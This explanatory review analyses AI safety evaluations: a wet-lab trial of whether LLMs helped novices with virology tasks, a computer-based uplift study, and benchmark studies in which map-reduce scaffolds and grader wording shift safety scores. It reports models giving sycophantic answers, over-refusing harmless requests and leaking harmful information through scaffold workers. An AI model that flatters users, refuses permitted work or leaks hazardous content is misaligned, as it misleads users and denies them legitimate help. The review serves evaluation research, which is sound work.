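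Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts the steps differently and gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, and the same people did every task, as in OpenAI's study. A better analysis uses the furthest step each person reached in a task, which gives a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

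Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's records on behalf of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that at the cloning step only 29 people in the AI group had chosen a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The original analysis had credited 56 with requesting the right materials, but many of them had asked for several materials, including wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the original count could lead a reader to conclude that the manual work was the hard part.

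The success rate at the manual stage is therefore 12 of 29 (41%), not 12 of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the other 27 would have failed anyway. But part of the low success rate came from wrong choices at a stage that people could do entirely on a computer, where AI should have been most useful. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, because better advice could prevent these mistakes even if nobody's manual skills improved.

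### Two accurate summaries

A developer who wanted to reassure the public could write: "In the largest trial of its kind, novices worked for eight weeks with the best AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. They completed the workflow no more often than novices with only the internet (5.2% versus 6.6%), and their belief that AI was helping them fell over time."

A campaigner could write: "Novices with AI did better on four of five tasks and at 21 of 22 steps. Among those who attended regularly, AI significantly raised success at cell culture. It may raise success on a typical task by as much as 2.6-fold, and today's models are better than those tested."

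Everything in both summaries is accurate. The developer leaves out that the first comparison is based on nine people, that the trial could easily have missed a doubling, and that most of the other results favoured AI. The campaigner leaves out the main outcome and the one task where the AI group did worse. The campaigner's "as much as 2.6-fold" is the top of an interval that extends down to a 26% reduction, and the cell culture result comes from the more favourable of two analyses and is not corrected for multiple tests.

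A fairer summary is that AI did not help novices a great deal but probably helped them a little with some of the work, and that the trial was too small to show whether this help leads to more completed workflows.

### How much weight the registered outcome deserves

Active Site registered the completion rate as the trial's primary outcome before it had any data. This kept it from later choosing whichever of the trial's dozens of comparisons suited it as the main result. The completion rate is therefore a good place to start for a reader who suspects selective reporting.

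However, a rate based on nine successes is imprecise even if the outcome was registered in advance. It should carry a lot of weight in judging whether AI had a very large effect, but little in judging whether it had a modest one.

The pooled model uses far more of the data, but Hong and colleagues designed it after they knew that few people had finished, and an analyst with that freedom can often find a more interesting answer. They limited this risk by choosing among four versions of the model based on how well each predicted held-out data, not on what it implied about AI, and by reporting that the other versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The result is a reasonable best guess and a good hypothesis for the next trial to test.

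Some decisions fall between the two categories. Active Site lowered the pass mark for virus production after the laboratory work had ended, because the original mark was unrealistic given the materials participants received. The team made this change before learning who had used AI, so it could not have picked a mark to favour either group.

Evaluators can also register intermediate results. Active Site registered a "milestone" for each task, a partial success short of the full one. In three of the four main tasks, more AI users reached the milestone. In the fourth, virus production, ten people in each group did. None of the differences was significant. More people reach milestones and individual steps than complete a whole workflow, so these measures can reveal smaller effects. But they are weaker evidence of danger, since a person who gets through most of the steps has still not made a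 virus. An evaluator could register both, with completion as the most important outcome and the furthest step reached as a more sensitive warning.

### The computer-based study

Another uplift study from February 2026 reached a conclusion that sounds entirely different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with or without AI. According to the abstract, novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without.

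The 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Multiplying the 5% itself by 4.16 would give 21%.

The choice of measure matters even more when comparing this study with the laboratory trial, because Hong and colleagues reported risk ratios:

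| Measure | Cell culture in the laboratory | Accuracy on the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 55% | about 5% |
| With AI | 69% | just over 17% |
| Difference | 14 pp | about 12 pp |
| Risk ratio | 1.25 | about 3.4 |
| Odds ratio | 1.8 | 4.16 |

The published ratios, 1.25 for cell culture and 4.16 for the computer task, suggest that AI helped far more on the computer, but the gain in percentage points was slightly larger in cell culture. Both comparisons are correct. Only 5% of people succeeded at the computer task without AI, so a small absolute gain produced a large ratio. In cell culture, 55% succeeded without AI, so the success rate couldn't double.

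In the computer-based study, too, which test shows the larger gain depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Average scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Zhang and colleagues describe the pathogen test as the most extreme case, with scores rising to about four times their original level. It has the larger gain in percentage points (31 against 23), but the virology test has the larger ratio (5.4 against 4.0).

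AI users did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a long virology task, they scored 53% and the group without AI scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key research paper for that task, which may have removed much of the advantage of having AI.

The two studies' results are compatible, even when converted to one scale, because one measured whether novices could find correct answers and the other measured whether they could get a procedure to work. Both also measured how well people used AI, as well as what the models could do. On several benchmarks, models working alone beat novices who had access to them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment.

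### How forecasters and commentators read the trial

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

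The typical forecaster thus expected AI to add about 15 percentage points, well above the 6.9-point upper end of the trial's interval. The trial could not settle whether AI had a small effect, but it did show that most of these forecasters had overestimated the effect.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest drop may reflect AI's small effect in the trial, but it may also reflect that the trial showed novices rarely succeed with or without AI, which had been disputed.

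Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters how a different result would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If a future trial found that 25% of an AI group succeeded and only 5% of an internet group did, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. So forecasters treated a fivefold increase in laboratory success as roughly doubling the risk of an outbreak, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skills.

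METR, an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial, published a co-author's reflections on it. The co-author found the result very informative because it surprised experts and established how well novices do without AI, but warned that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might not, but many may have been slow to learn how to use the models. The trial also tested only novices, and people with some training might gain more from the same advice. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the trial one of the most rigorous attempts so far to ground the debate in empirical evidence, and the overall picture nuanced.

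The trial's models are now more than a year old. Forecasters who had seen the results expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written prompts better. However, they assessed the models' advice and did not test new participants in a laboratory. Reflection's trial of Beam used a 2026 model but involved no laboratory work.

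METR's post proposes running trials like Active Site's about twice a year. A repeat of the same size would probably detect a gain of 15 percentage points, which the post gives as an example of a result that would matter for policy. Detecting smaller gains would take a bigger trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate requires about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

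## The Safety Under Scaffolding study

The biology trials had too few participants to settle much. Benchmarks rarely have that problem, because a model can answer thousands of questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) analysed 60,112 answers from six models, enough to estimate an overall effect to within about a percentage point. But that effect is an average across models and benchmarks whose results differed widely, some in opposite directions. By October 2026 Gringras had also corrected the data, which changed several of the study's best-known figures.

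### Design

Developers usually run safety benchmarks by sending a model a question and grading the reply. Companies often put the same model inside a scaffold that calls it several times. Gringras, a physician by training, wanted to know whether safety scores from direct use still hold inside a scaffold. He tested six models as they stood in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. He used each model directly and in three scaffolds:

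- **ReAct**: the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Multi-agent**: a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- **Map-reduce**: the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the results.

"Safe" means something different on each of the four benchmarks:

- **BBQ** (800 items) tests for social bias with questions about people in short passages. The safe answer is the correct one, which is "unknown" if the passage doesn't settle the question.
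- **TruthfulQA** (817 items) asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and the safe answer is the true one.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench** (500 items together) test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.
- **Sycophancy** (500 items) has a user state an opinion and then ask for the model's. The safe answer is the one that goes against the user, so a model that agrees with the user on the merits still counts as sycophantic.

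The first, second and fourth benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a fixed rule extracted the chosen letter from each response. A grader model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored XSTest and OR-Bench.

Every model got the same items in every configuration, which produced 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that were recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro therefore has no sycophancy results.

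### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Map-reduce works in three stages. The model first reads the whole question and writes sub-questions. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, then answer one sub-question each without seeing the original. A final call, the reducer, reads the original question and the workers' answers and picks an option.

The options get lost because the model rarely copies them into the sub-questions. Suppose a passage mentions a grandfather and his grandson, and the question is who struggled with a phone. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "cannot be determined". A worker may receive only "Who struggled with the phone?", with nothing to indicate that "cannot be determined" is an acceptable answer. The reducer receives all three options, but it also receives the worker's confident guess.

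Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to check this. Half of the original questions contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker inputs did. He then tested a variant that gives every worker the options, using 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items:

| Model | Safe answers of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
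| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Losing the options probably explains much of Opus's decline but apparently none of Llama 4's. The variant also told workers to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

### What the pooled effect tells a buyer

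Across all models and benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras also expresses this as a *number needed to harm*, a measure from medicine for the number of patients treated per extra patient harmed. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk. Here 1/0.073 is about 14, so map-reduce produces roughly one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions (95% confidence interval 12 to 16).

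The figure of 14 applies only to this mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the score on TruthfulQA by 19.3 points, or about one extra wrong answer in every five questions, but raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points. A company whose users mostly ask factual questions should expect a much larger decline than the pooled figure suggests. The pooled figure also counts a popular misconception and a needless refusal as equal harms.

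The number needed to harm is also a net figure, based on the number of safe answers that map-reduce makes unsafe minus the number of unsafe answers it makes safe. As a control, Gringras ran the scaffolds on questions about facts such as how AI models work. Map-reduce changed whether the answer was correct on 30.9% of these questions, but the overall score fell by only 0.8 points.

Pooling hides the most on sycophancy. The table gives the share of answers that went against the user's opinion, so higher is better:

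| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |
| Pooled | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 pp |

The pooled change of 0.4 points is correct as an average over these five models, and a company that split its traffic equally among them could use it. It is nearly useless to someone buying only one. On these items, map-reduce leads Opus to give one more sycophantic answer in every six, and Llama 4 to give about one fewer in every five.

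The changes alone don't show which model to buy. Under map-reduce, Llama 4 improved and Opus got worse, but Opus still scored slightly higher, with its lead shrinking from 38 points to 2.4. Opus's resistance to sycophancy is therefore a good reason to pay more for it if a buyer plans to use the model directly, but not much of a reason if they plan to use map-reduce.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions on half the items, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. When they did, Opus went against the user 19% of the time, compared with 46% when they didn't. This is consistent with Opus passing the user's views on to its workers, which then defer to them. But Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results, and the items that prompt such mentions may be ones where Opus would have agreed with the user anyway.

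Part of Opus's decline depends on how the analyst treats unreadable answers. Under map-reduce, the extraction rule found no valid answer in 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses. The main analysis counts these as unsafe, and Opus falls by 14.7 points across the three multiple-choice benchmarks. Excluding them reduces the decline to 10.7 points.

### Significant and equivalent at once

The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the pooled score by 0.8 points. The ReAct effect was statistically significant (P = 0.017 after correction for three comparisons), but Gringras also concluded that ReAct is practically equivalent to direct use. These findings are compatible because an effect can be statistically distinguishable from zero and still fall within the margin treated as negligible.

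An equivalence test, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommended for uplift studies, checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter, whereas a significance test checks whether they rule out an effect of exactly zero. Gringras had registered a margin of 2 points because he thought smaller differences were unlikely to affect a decision about using a model. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of 2 points or more and the other to rule out a rise of 2 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the analyst declares equivalence. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2.

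The 95% interval for ReAct runs from −1.2 to −0.2. The interval excludes zero, so ReAct probably has an effect, and it stays well inside the margin, so the effect is probably small.

ReAct's significance also depends on how the analyst calculates the interval. Every model answered the same items with and without the scaffold, so a paired analysis cancels out most of the variation in item difficulty. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives an interval of −1.7 to +0.2, so ReAct is no longer significant, though it is equivalent under both analyses.

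The multi-agent scaffold also passes the equivalence test, but this is less reassuring because its small pooled effect combines a loss on BBQ with an average gain on the other benchmarks. On BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, apparently because the critic treated well-supported conclusions as stereotypes. On questions where the passage doesn't give the answer, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. Overall BBQ accuracy therefore fell by about 7.6 points, which implies an average gain of a little over 2 points on the other benchmarks. When Gringras tested each benchmark separately, the multi-agent scaffold was equivalent to direct use on only one of the four, and ReAct on three.

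The choice of margin is also a judgment. A 2-point drop from 70% is modest, but a drop from 98% to 96% doubles the number of failures.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Because questions lost their answer options under map-reduce, Gringras tested how much the answer format alone matters. He put 220 questions to five of the models, with and without options, and collected 4,400 new answers. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the open-ended ones.

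| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

The question format can change which model looks best. On multiple-choice sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 42.1%. On open-ended versions of the same items, Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 60.0%.

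These differences come from a retest in which both the answering conditions and the grading method changed. The models may really behave better when they don't see a sycophantic option, or the grader may be more generous than the fixed rule. In an early post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras argued that a generous grader would also have raised the scores on the two knowledge tests, which didn't happen. The October version withdraws that argument because the grader had different instructions for each benchmark and could be generous on some but not others. The test of facts about AI also had only ten questions, so its interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

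The BBQ result has changed a lot since the early post, which reported a multiple-choice score of 83% and a gap of 16.2 points. The open-ended scores stayed the same, but the multiple-choice scores rose by 14 answers out of 120 for four of the models and by 12 for DeepSeek, all on questions where the right answer is "unknown". Gringras doesn't explain the change. Correcting the answer key for about seven questions would produce such an even rise, while collecting new answers probably wouldn't. If the key was corrected, regrading stored answers removed more than two thirds of the gap.

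The October version also undermined the original explanation for the gap. The share that came from "unknown" questions fell from 76% in the earlier version to 21%. The higher figure had suggested that the multiple-choice format pushed models into biased guesses.

Gringras also changed his reading of the map-reduce result. In the early post he called it "actually a format finding", partly because map-reduce had almost no effect within either format. But the scaffold in the format study had its splitting step switched off, so every worker saw the full question. That comparison can't show what happens when workers lose the answer options. The variant that restores the options is better evidence.

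### Rescoring stored answers

Some of the study's largest swings came from reanalysis of stored answers. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals with a rule that looked for keywords, although Gringras had registered a plan to use a grader model. When he applied the grader model to the same answers, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be wrong or badly exaggerated:

| Finding | Keyword rule | Grader model | Effect of regrading |
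|---|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce makes models refuse too often | +32.1 pp | +1.2 pp | Almost disappears |
| Exact agreement between three models collapses under map-reduce | −28.6 pp | 0.0 pp | Disappears |
| DeepSeek becomes softer on borderline requests | −14.2 pp | +3.6 pp | Reverses |
| Workers leak harmful information | 39.3% of answers | 4.4% of answers | Shrinks to a ninth |
| Models differ in the stage at which they refuse | Three distinct types | All refuse mainly at the final stage | Holds only for clear-cut requests |

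Gringras describes the last finding as refined and the second as reversed, although the second went from −28.6 to zero, so it disappeared rather than reversed. The keyword rule failed mainly on long refusals. When a model explained at length why it wouldn't help, it used many of the same words as a helpful answer, and the rule labelled the refusal "partial compliance".

The corrected figures also have limits. The refusal comparisons rest on 168 responses. The percentages are consistent with 28 borderline requests, each put to three models with and without map-reduce. If so, DeepSeek's reversal to +3.6 points would reflect a difference of one request. For the leaks, the grader model rechecked only the 160 answers that the keyword rule had flagged, so the 4.4% figure excludes any leaks the rule missed.

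Even the rule for extracting an answer letter from a response can change a model's score. Llama 4 tends to discuss several options before choosing one, so Gringras scored the last option it named, which raised its BBQ accuracy in one set of runs from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, an extraction rule mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter whenever a model began with "I can determine that". This error produced a 48-point gap between two scaffolds on the facts about AI, and fixing the rule reduced the gap to 15 points. Other studies have found similar effects from changing a grader's instructions.

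### Hundreds of analyses at once

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis with every combination, and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. If nearly all the estimates agree, no single choice is responsible for the result.

Gringras listed 29 choices and varied three of them in his main curve. He used three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models (all six, all but Opus, and all but DeepSeek), and two ways of treating unreadable answers, for 18 analyses. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. A broader exploratory curve varied nine choices, for 384 analyses. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 256 that included it, significantly so in 237. Nobody could reasonably attribute the map-reduce result to a convenient choice among these options.

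The result for the multi-agent scaffold is less clear. The main estimate is a fall of 0.8 points, but Gringras writes that 74.2% of the analyses in the exploratory curve show a significant improvement. He gives this figure once, in a discussion of grading methods, and no table or appendix shows which choices lead to an improvement.

His other results suggest two likely reasons, the choice of benchmarks and the choice of models. The multi-agent effect is positive on average when BBQ is left out. The exploratory curve also covers only five of the six models, and the missing one may be Mistral, which Gringras added after registering the other five. Mistral did worst with the multi-agent scaffold on multiple-choice questions, where its score fell by 4.8 points. Without Mistral, the average effect on those questions is about zero.

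The 74.2% figure shows that the sign of the multi-agent effect depends on the analysis, so neither "slightly harmful" nor "mostly helpful" is a safe summary. It isn't the probability that the scaffold helps, because the analyses all reuse the same answers and so aren't independent evidence. The percentage also depends on which options the analyst included, and adding more combinations without BBQ would raise it.

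A specification curve also can't reveal an error that all the analyses share. Gringras found the mistake with the pronoun "I" by reading the models' answers next to their scores.

### The reliability of a single safety score

The benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, about 33 times as much as the scaffold. Much of this reflects difficulty, since models without a scaffold gave safe answers to 91% of BBQ items and 34% of sycophancy items. A hard benchmark lowers every model's score but may not change their order. To judge whether one overall score can rank models, the analyst needs to know whether the same models do well on different benchmarks.

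The *generalizability coefficient*, G, measures this. It estimates how far differences between models' average scores would persist if the evaluator had picked other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. With four of each, the formula is:

G = M / (M + S/4 + B/4 + R/16)

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. S and B are the variances due to models responding differently to different scaffolds and benchmarks, respectively, and R is the remaining variance. G is 1 when the averages reflect only the lasting differences between models, and 0 when they reflect none of them.

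In the October version, G is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimate of M is 0.00069, which corresponds to a typical lasting difference of about 2.6 points between a model and the average. The other terms add up to about three times as much variance, which corresponds to a typical error of 4.5 points from the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds. Most of that error comes from B, so more benchmarks would help. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

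The early version reported a G of 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752. On the project page for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras wrote that safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". The early post went further and claimed that no composite score from these data had any reliability.

The main change since then is the removal of the mislabelled Gemini answers. Gemini 3 Pro was among the best models on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but the early post listed it last on sycophancy, at 6.0%. That score belonged to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining two models under one name created a model that seemed excellent on some benchmarks and terrible on another, which inflated B and lowered G. Once the sycophancy answers were gone, Gemini had a gap in its results, and the main calculation needs complete data, so Gringras dropped Gemini and used the other five models. He also reports what happens under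 other choices:

| Data used | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| Five models with complete results (main estimate) | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Six models, with a method that allows gaps | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

The calculation on the data before the exclusions still gives zero, so the exclusions explain the change from 0.000 to 0.251.

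But the early wording was too strong even for the early data. A G of zero means that average scores don't reliably distinguish the models, not that the rankings reverse, and the interval reached 0.752, which is compatible with fairly good reliability. Any estimate from only five or six models would be imprecise. The advice not to approve a model on the basis of one combined score still holds in a weaker form, since Gringras now says that nobody has shown such a score to be reliable, whereas he first said he had shown it to be worthless.

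Removing Gemini's sycophancy answers also made its comparison with Opus misleading. Gemini looks much safer on multiple-choice questions asked directly, scoring 93.5% to Opus's 84.5%, but only Opus's score includes the sycophancy items, the hardest in the study. On BBQ and TruthfulQA alone, Opus scored about 95%, slightly above Gemini. The invented Models A and B showed the same kind of reversal, and here it arose from a justified correction to the data.

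### Limits of the study

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Opus had the highest sycophancy score in direct use and the highest overall score among the models with complete results. Gringras registered the main analysis in advance, used the same code for every model and published the code. Leaving out Opus's answers doesn't change the map-reduce finding, but the small ReAct and multi-agent effects are no longer significant. It also can't remove Opus's influence on the prompts and extraction rules, which may suit the way Opus writes. Gringras considers that a moderate risk and wants another team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

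AI models also did most of the grade checking. Opus regraded a sample of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, including some on its own answers, and audited 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers. Gringras says that regrading by humans who didn't know the original scores would be a stronger check.

The study also departed from its registered plan. The sycophancy items Gringras first registered turned out to be factual questions, so he kept them as the control and added real sycophancy items in an addendum. An earlier Claude model had generated both sets, which may bias Opus's results in either direction.

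The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, and Gringras doesn't know whether tests for dangerous knowledge or deception are equally sensitive to format. He wrote the scaffolds himself and kept them simple, so the 7.3-point fall under his map-reduce may not hold for other systems of that type. In one small comparison, using DeepSeek on 50 BBQ items, his map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a commercial alternative built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lowered it by 4. In the LangChain version, the workers could see the original question.

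## Graders, unclear answers and combined rankings

Several of Gringras's findings changed when he replaced a keyword rule with a grader model. Much smaller changes in grading can also shift a model's unsafe rate. These shifts don't always matter to someone choosing between models, because a stricter grader may raise every model's rate without changing their order. The order is less reliable when graders leave many answers undecided, or when an analyst combines benchmarks that test for different dangers.

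### Twelve versions of the grading instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* kept the answers and the grader fixed and changed only the grader's instructions. Six models each responded once to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six models, graded every answer twelve times.

All twelve versions of the instructions defined a harmful answer as one that gives specific, actionable information for carrying out the request. Six told the grader to check the answer claim by claim, and six told it to judge the answer as a whole. Half of each group described the grader as a safety expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

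Rewording accounted for most of the variation. Across all twelve versions, a model's harmful rate varied by 13.4 percentage points on average. Among three wordings of a single combination, the average variation was as high as 10.8 points. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1% when the grader's system prompt was to evaluate answers "using claim-level decomposition", and 35.1% when it was to decompose and evaluate them "at the claim level".

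Four of the twelve versions show what happened to the ranking (figures are harmful rates):

| Instructions | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By claim, expert, wording 2 | 13.3% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| By claim, neutral, wording 3 | 35.1% | 26.6% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| As a whole, expert, wording 1 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
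| By claim, neutral, wording 2 | 17.8% | 11.9% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

From the first row to the second, five of the six rates more than double, but the order stays the same. GLM-5 and Sonnet swap places in the third row, and Kimi and Sonnet swap places in the fourth.

*Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average tau between versions was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96). Six models form 15 pairs, so two versions typically ordered at most one pair differently.

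The study also reports reversal rates that sound much worse, such as 83.6% for GLM-5 and Sonnet and 67.9% for Kimi and Sonnet. It redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times and counted how often at least two of the twelve versions put a pair in opposite orders. The 83.6% means that the versions rarely all agreed on the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet, not that the order usually reversed. On the actual 400 requests, GLM-5 had the higher harmful rate under nine versions, Sonnet did under two, and they tied under one. Kimi did better than Sonnet under eleven versions, and no other pair changed places.

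Most of the instability came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve versions. The rate varied by 5.4 points or less in each of the other six categories, including harassment, where it didn't vary. The copyright rate probably varied so much because people can reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so this swing moves the overall rate by about 10 points, while the other categories together could move it by less than 3. Someone worried about weapons or cybercrime would get a steadier figure by leaving copyright out, although the 4.3-point swing on chemical and biological requests is still large compared with their average harmful rate of 5.5%.

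The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which of the twelve versions is most accurate. A second experiment used three grader models, and the average tau fell to 0.74, meaning that about two of 15 pairs were ranked in opposite order. But one of the new graders, GLM-5, was used for all the third wordings, which had also produced higher harmful rates with Sonnet. The experiment can't separate the effect of the grader from the effect of the wording.

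### Unclear answers

Many graders have a third option for answers that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, and the analyst has to decide how to count these answers. Suppose two models, D and E, each answer 100 harmful requests. Model D gives 80 safe answers, 15 unclear ones and 5 unsafe ones. Model E gives 85 safe answers, 2 unclear ones and 13 unsafe ones.

| Treatment of unclear answers | Model D's unsafe rate | Model E's unsafe rate | Safer model |
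|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 5% | 13% | D |
| Leave out of the total | 5.9% | 13.3% | D |
| Count each as half unsafe | 12.5% | 14% | D |
| Count as unsafe | 20% | 15% | E |

If the same share *w* of each model's unclear answers is unsafe, Model D's true unsafe rate is 5 + 15*w* percent and Model E's is 13 + 2*w* percent. Model D is safer as long as *w* is below 8/13, or about 62%. But the share could differ between the models, so the counts show only that Model D's rate is between 5% and 20% and Model E's is between 13% and 15%. In an example this small, someone could determine which model is safer by reading the 17 unclear answers.

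Real benchmarks can produce far more unclear answers than that. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 language models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They collected 715,312 graded answers on four safety benchmarks. Safe answers scored 1, harmful ones 0 and unclear ones 0.5. On HarmBench, an answer is unclear if it neither complies with the request nor explicitly refuses it.

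Shaik and colleagues had two graders score 16 of the models' answers to HarmBench and to Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests. One grader, GPT-4o, labelled 55% of the HarmBench answers unclear, but only 6% of the answers to Simple Safety Tests. They then recalculated the rankings with the unclear answers counted as harmful, counted as safe, left out, or given a quarter or three quarters of a point. A model's position varied by an average of 7.4 places out of 16 on HarmBench, and by less than one place on Simple Safety Tests.

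Two of the small models closely resemble the invented ones. On HarmBench, Google's Gemma 3-1B gave harmful answers to 1% of requests and unclear answers to 40%. Meta's Llama 3.2-1B gave harmful answers to 10% and unclear answers to 23%. Both have an average score of 0.79, so the usual method ranks them equally. Gemma looks much safer if unclear answers count as safe (1% versus 10% harmful), but Llama looks safer if they count as harmful (33% versus 41%).

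Unclear answers often reflect a lack of ability. Shaik and colleagues found more of them on harder prompts and among less fluent answers, and larger models produced far fewer on one of the same benchmarks. OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, gave harmful answers to only 1% of HarmBench requests, but 82% of its answers were unclear. A model that produced only gibberish would score 0.5 on this scale, ahead of danube3.1, a more capable small model that scored 0.36 because it gave harmful answers to 47% of requests.

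Someone deploying a weak model might be happy with that result, since gibberish is harmless. But it is weak evidence about whether the model would refuse if it understood the request, which matters if the developer later makes the model more capable.

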